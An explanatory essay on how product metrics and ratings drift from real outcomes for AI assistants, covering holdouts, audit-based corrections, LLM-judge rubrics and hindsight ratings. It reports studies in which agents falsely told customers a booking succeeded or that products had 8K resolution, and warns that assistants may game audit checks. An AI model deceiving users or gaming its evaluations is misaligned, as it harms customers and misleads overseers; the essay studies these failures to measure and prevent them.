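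For a digital product, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) imagines a streaming service that gets loyal subscribers to watch much more while slightly putting off subscribers who were thinking of leaving. Total viewing rises, but more people cancel. An AI tutor could have the same problem. Suppose it has 500 keen pupils and 500 struggling ones, and the company releases a new version with games:

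| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Keen pupils, weekly practice | 100 min | 130 min |
| Keen pupils who pass the exam | 90% | 90% |
| Struggling pupils, weekly practice | 40 min | 35 min |
| Struggling pupils who pass the exam | 60% | 54% |
| All pupils, weekly practice | 70 min | 82.5 min |
| All pupils who pass the exam | 75% | 72% |

With both versions, pupils who practise more are more likely to pass. But the overall pass rate falls to 72% with the new version, because the extra practice goes to pupils who don't need it. An analyst using the old data would predict that 12.5 more minutes of practice would raise the rate to about 81%, because in that data 60 more minutes went with a pass rate 30 points higher.

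The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, and each suggests a question to ask about a proposed change:

- Could it affect the outcome without going through the proxy? A refund assistant that spends fewer turns checking orders can lose refunds however pleased its customers are.
- Does something else influence both the proxy and the outcome? In the streaming example, people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so the correlation exaggerates what extra viewing achieves.
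- Does the change raise the proxy for the same people whose outcome depends on it? The AI tutor fails here.

These questions can warn of a paradox but can't rule one out. For that, the company has to observe the outcome in both groups.

### Long-run holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Comparing the two groups helps the company separate the effects of an update from a general change in users' standards. Both groups live through the same seasons and news, so a change that affects everyone's ratings equally cancels out.

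Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected evidence on such experiments from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Several long experiments had reversed their early results:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | Most activity measures up after a month | Activity down after two years |
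| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent up after a year |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

As an experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, much as the GAUGE researchers weakened their agents. People worked harder at rewriting their searches, which a count of searches would record as more activity, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

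The experts nevertheless agreed that such reversals are rare. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix, and in 95% of them the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But two months may be too short to reveal a change like Facebook's. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so the experiments that run longer aren't typical. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

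Reversals were more common when a platform changed the quality of its content, charged users more aggressively or altered prices. Making an assistant more flattering seems closest to a change in content quality, so the overall rarity of reversals shouldn't reassure AI companies much.

A proxy that predicted the outcome in past experiments can also stop predicting it once a team tries to raise the proxy. One expert gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without giving users a better reason to stay. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments to check any proxy, and conclude that there is "no substitute" for them.

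A company that runs a holdout has to maintain the old version and may deprive some users of real improvements. If it keeps updating the new version, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates, and it can be hard to tell which one caused the drift.

The long-term outcomes in these experiments were also mostly business results, such as activity and retention. To find out whether people are better off, the company has to audit the same outcome, such as refunds, in the holdout and among everyone else.

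## How to correct a drifting metric

A company can use the audits that detect drift to correct for it. If the company knows how much the metric overstated success in a few hundred checked cases, it can subtract that amount from the average for all the cases it didn't check.

### Correcting an average with audited cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out how to do this with predictions from any machine-learning model. Suppose the refund shop has 10,000 conversations in a month, and a model reads each one and predicts the probability that the customer got the right refund. The predictions average 0.78. Staff then check the payment records for 400 conversations chosen at random. In those 400, the predictions average 0.77, but only 66% of customers got the right refund. The model was too optimistic by 0.11, so the shop subtracts 0.11 from the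 average for all 10,000:

$$0.78 - (0.77 - 0.66) = 0.67$$

The uncertainty comes mostly from the audit. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 and its predictions one of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval is:

$$0.67 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45^2}{400} + \frac{0.20^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.67 \pm 0.04$$

A shop that used the predictions without correcting them would have reported 78%, with a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, even though that estimate was 11 points too high.

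In this example, though, the model adds little to the audit. The 400 checked cases alone give an estimate of 0.66 with a margin of 0.046, compared with 0.044 after the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of audits needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. The standard deviations above imply an R² of about 0.11, so using the model is equivalent to adding 40 to 50 audits. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, R² would be 0.64, and about 144 audits with the model would be as informative as 400 without it.

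With a very poor model, the original method can give a wider interval than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by using the data to set the predictions' weight, and reports that the result is essentially never worse than ignoring them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that bad predictions waste effort but don't make the interval invalid.

The correction is valid only if the 400 audited cases are a random draw from the same conversations as the 10,000. If staff checked only the cases that customers complained about, they would find too many failures and over-correct. The model also can't have learned from the audited cases, because its errors on them would then be smaller than its errors elsewhere. A shop that wants to use audits to improve the model could tune it on half of them and calculate the correction from the other half.

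### When the product changes

Suppose the shop releases a new version of its assistant that promises refunds more confidently. The average prediction rises to 0.84, while true success falls to 0.60. Subtracting last month's correction of 0.11 gives an estimate of 0.73, so the shop would report a gain of six points when success had fallen by about seven. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain kinds of shift in the data, but the shop still has to check some of the new version's refunds to learn how wrong the model is about them.

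For the same reason, each version in an A/B test needs its own audit. Assistant B from the first section satisfied more users than A but solved fewer problems. The shop could use the thumbs as its prediction and correct them in two ways:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 68% | 79% |
| Corrected by the average error of both | 59.5% | 70.5% |
| Corrected by each assistant's own error | 70% | 60% |

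Subtracting the same 8.5 points from both assistants' figures corrects the average but leaves B ahead. The shop wanted to know how the assistants rank, and a shared correction can't change that.

### Better rubrics for LLM judges

A company can correct an LLM judge in the same way. If 60% of the audited conversations that got top marks succeeded, the company can treat a top mark as a 60% chance of success. This works only for conversations like the audited ones. GAUGE's adjustment for customer types made the judge worse on a type left out of the adjustment. Chen and colleagues recommend testing any new rubric weights on fresh conversations. Otherwise, a company can't tell whether it has found a better rubric or fitted the quirks of one sample.

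Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, rewrote the judge's rubric to reduce over-crediting, where a judge passes a conversation that reads well although the task failed. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service tasks in GAUGE, which has the same kind of database check. A judge with an ordinary rubric first marked a batch of conversations. The researchers then gave a language model the conversations the judge had got wrong, along with the true results, and it proposed a new rubric. They repeated this, kept the rubric that agreed best with the outcomes in a separate set, and tested it on 62 conversations they had not used earlier.

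Of those 62 conversations, 52 had failed. The ordinary rubric passed 9 of the failures, and the new rubric passed 6. In one of the three failures that only the new rubric caught, the booking system had rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the flight was "successfully booked".

Quinn and colleagues describe this as over-crediting "about half as often", but 6 is only a third fewer than 9. The difference could also be due to chance, because the two judges disagreed on only three conversations. If they were equally good, all three would favour the same judge a quarter of the time. Both judges recognised only 2 of the 10 successes. Of the eight conversations that the new rubric passed, six (75%) had failed, which is hardly better than the 84% failure rate overall. A judge that failed every conversation would never over-credit, so the false-pass rate should be reported with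 the share of successes the judge recognised.

The researchers used one small model, with 7 billion parameters, as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might make better use of the new rubric. On a second benchmark, about online shopping, the new rubric ranked conversations slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones on average. Writing a rubric from known failures is sensible, but this study is too small to confirm that it works.

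### Combining short-term measures in a surrogate index

An audit can't help in time if the outcome is a year away, but a surrogate index can predict that outcome from several short-term measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weight of each measure from older data in which the outcome is also known.

Take an AI tutor whose pupils sit an exam in the summer. Suppose that in past years each extra point on the weekly quiz went with 0.5 points on the exam, and each extra exercise that pupils solved without help went with 2 points. In an A/B test, a new version raises quiz scores by 4 points but lowers the number of exercises solved without help by 1.5. The predicted effect on the exam is:

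$$(4 \times 0.5) - (1.5 \times 2) = -1 \text{ point}$$

A school that looked only at the quiz would have expected a gain.

Besides the surrogacy and comparability assumptions described earlier, the calculation requires that users were randomly assigned to the new version, as in an A/B test, or that the researchers can adjust for whatever determined who got it. Surrogacy would fail here if the new version affected exam results other than through the quiz and the exercises. A company usually can't test this, because its experiment doesn't include the outcomes, and the older data that does include them predates the new version.

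Athey and colleagues could test surrogacy because they had complete data on a job-training programme in four parts of California. They hid the long-term results for one area, Riverside, and tried to predict them from its short-term records and data from the other three areas. Estimates based on the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records were close to the programme's measured effects over nine years. For employment, the standard errors were 35% smaller than with the real long-term data, about the same gain in precision as more than doubling the sample.

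The smaller errors give a narrower interval, but that interval covers only statistical noise. If surrogacy or comparability fails, the estimate can be wrong by much more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the index overestimates long-term effects when something unobserved, such as a pupil's enthusiasm, raises both the short-term measures and the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, in which methods that relied on ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

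Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results in several studies. This is more feasible for job training programmes, which resemble one another, than for AI assistants, whose makers may change what the product does several times a year.

Commercial results are encouraging but limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index against 18 months of revenue. From the second month on, the index's estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

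The Netflix decisions nearly always matched the two-month results but still missed many of the successes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 14-day index would have supported launching only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results supported. Overall agreement was higher, probably because many of the tests had no clear effect either way, which makes agreement easy.

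The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together mostly preferred simple indices to elaborate ones. Managers want to know why a number moved, and they stop trusting an index nobody can explain. A simple index also makes it easier to see which of its parts a team has learned to exploit.

### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company with hundreds of finished A/B tests can instead look at which short-term measures moved in line with the long-term outcome. In Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, the quality of a proxy is the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true long-term effect. It depends on two things:

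$$\text{quality} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect on the proxy, and signal is how much the true effect varies from one test to another. Noise shrinks as the test includes more users, so the best proxy for a small test may not be the best for a large one. The numbers in this example are invented:

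| | Repeat complaints | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true effects, *r* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Noise/signal in a small test | 15 | 1.25 |
| Quality in a small test | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Quality with ten times as many users | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Repeat complaints follow the outcome much more closely than the thumbs do, but in a small test they are so noisy that the thumbs are the better guide. (A fall in complaints counts as a gain here.)

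Past tests can make a useless proxy look good. If one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the long-term measure will be higher in that group, even if the tested change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate how much chance agreement each test contains and remove it before choosing the weights.

They tried the method on 307 tests of a recommendation system, judging the weights on tests they had not used to choose them. Their combination of three measures had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the same three and 0.26 for the best single measure. Under their assumptions, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy and the true long-term effect point in the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the tested changes probably made little difference, so some of the wrong calls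 would have done no harm, but the proxy was still a weak guide to any single launch.

The method assumes that a new test comes from the same population as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues found no strong evidence against this in their data, but warn that the method may not suit settings where conditions keep changing. A first attempt to train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for example, has no similar past tests to draw on. Companies also stop obviously harmful tests early, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, so they have fewer long-run results for harmful changes than for good ones.

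### Asking again after the outcome

These corrections all leave users' ratings as they are, but a company can also collect better ratings by waiting to ask until users know what happened. The refund shop could write to customers two weeks after the chat and ask whether the right amount had arrived. The customer who gave a thumbs up to a false promise could then change her answer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training an assistant on such late ratings. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. The researchers scored the real outcome as −1 if the customer bought something without the feature and 0 if she bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest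 suitable product.

A larger language model played the customers during training. When it rated the chatbot straight after each conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the real outcome got worse, which is drift under optimisation pressure. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then had the larger model simulate the purchase and its result before rating the chatbot. A chatbot trained on those ratings told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

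The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each person one of the two chatbots. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product had the feature they needed.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
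| Real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found them equally good, but people who used the first were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

The method removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. False promises therefore can't improve its rating. But if the simulation is consistently wrong about which purchases disappoint people, the chatbot will learn those mistakes in training. That risk is small when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution. It would be much greater for advice after a quarrel, where the simulator would have to predict whether a friendship recovers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with several stages would need a more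 elaborate simulation.

Asking real users later has different problems. Fewer of them will answer, and those who do may be the ones with complaints. Some still won't know that the advice was bad. The answers may also arrive after the company has replaced the version they describe.

### Privacy limits on following up

To find out what happened after a conversation, a company has to keep a link between the conversation and the person. A shop whose assistant handles refunds already has that link in its order records. A company that runs a general assistant may have no record of whether a user applied for a job or saw a doctor, and many people would object if it tried to find out.

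A company can reduce the intrusion by following up only a small random sample, hiding names from the staff who check the cases and deleting the link afterwards. It can also ask for consent, but if the people who agree differ from the rest, the correction applies only to them. For sensitive conversations, a company may have to accept a less representative audit, or test the assistant on volunteers who know they are in a study.

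### Outcome checks that can block a launch

A corrected estimate has no effect if the company launches whatever wins the A/B test. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. A shop could adopt a similar rule by deciding before each test which outcome it will check and how large a drop in it would stop the launch.

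The size of the audit limits how strict the rule can be. Suppose the old version succeeds in 66% of cases and the shop audits 400 conversations with each version. The 95% interval for the difference is then about 6.6 points either way, and the shop has to choose between two kinds of mistake:

- If it blocks a launch only when the audit shows a statistically significant fall, it will miss a real fall of five points about two thirds of the time.
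- If it launches only when the audit rules out a fall of more than three points, it will block about six out of seven changes that make no difference.

Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 1,900 audits per version. At ten minutes each, the 3,800 audits for two versions would take more than 600 hours of staff time. Large platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so they can't do this for each one. They could reserve full audits for changes likely to make the rating diverge from the outcome, such as a new reward signal or a new instruction about tone, and check the combined effect of smaller changes in a long-run holdout.

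The experts at that workshop treated estimated effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision. Managers may know, for example, that a new test differs from the ones behind the index, and Sigerson and colleagues think it is appropriate to adjust for that. This discretion is useful, but it also lets a team that wants to launch explain away a bad result, which is harder to do when a threshold is fixed in advance.

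### Separate audits and lower stakes

A team with hundreds of audited refunds will want to train the assistant on them, and this will probably work better than training on thumbs ratings. But the audited results then become a target too, and the assistant may learn to satisfy the check in ways that don't help customers, for instance by steering difficult cases into a category the check doesn't cover. The company needs a second set of cases that never enters training, ideally with a different kind of check. For example, it could train on the refund system's records and audit against the bank's. Even a measure that nobody trains on can lose its value as a check, as happened with the freelance marketplace's private scores.

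Lowering the stakes attached to a metric reduces the pressure to distort it. Medicare did this when it removed the pain questions from its payment formula for hospitals. A company could stop tying bonuses to satisfaction scores but keep collecting them. It can also give the rating less weight in training or stop training earlier. In Meta's experiment, the moderate weight on love reactions reduced helpfulness far less than the aggressive one did.

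Reducing the stakes attached to a metric has a drawback if the metric still mostly tracks the outcome. Staff have less reason to improve the service, and giving the metric less weight in training loses real gains along with false ones. A company can choose the weight better if it audits the outcome at several different weights.

### A replacement metric can drift too

A metric that replaces a bad one may also drift. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogate indices from older notification experiments can become outdated as the experiments change. Tests on past data also favour a new metric, because nobody was trying to raise it when the data were collected.

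*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past A/B tests to estimate what the company would have gained by basing launches on a new proxy instead of the old one. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. The 123 tests are good evidence that the new proxy was better when Netflix chose it, but they can't show whether it stayed better once teams knew it would decide their launches.

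The objection is a reason to keep auditing after the switch, but it doesn't justify keeping a metric that has already failed. Audits can also become less reliable. Staff who check refunds for their own department may come to count doubtful cases as correct, much as some English ambulance services "corrected" their response times. Checkers have less reason to do this if they don't know which version handled a case and their pay doesn't depend on the result. If they also re-check a few dozen old cases each year, a change in their standards will show up as different verdicts on the same refunds.
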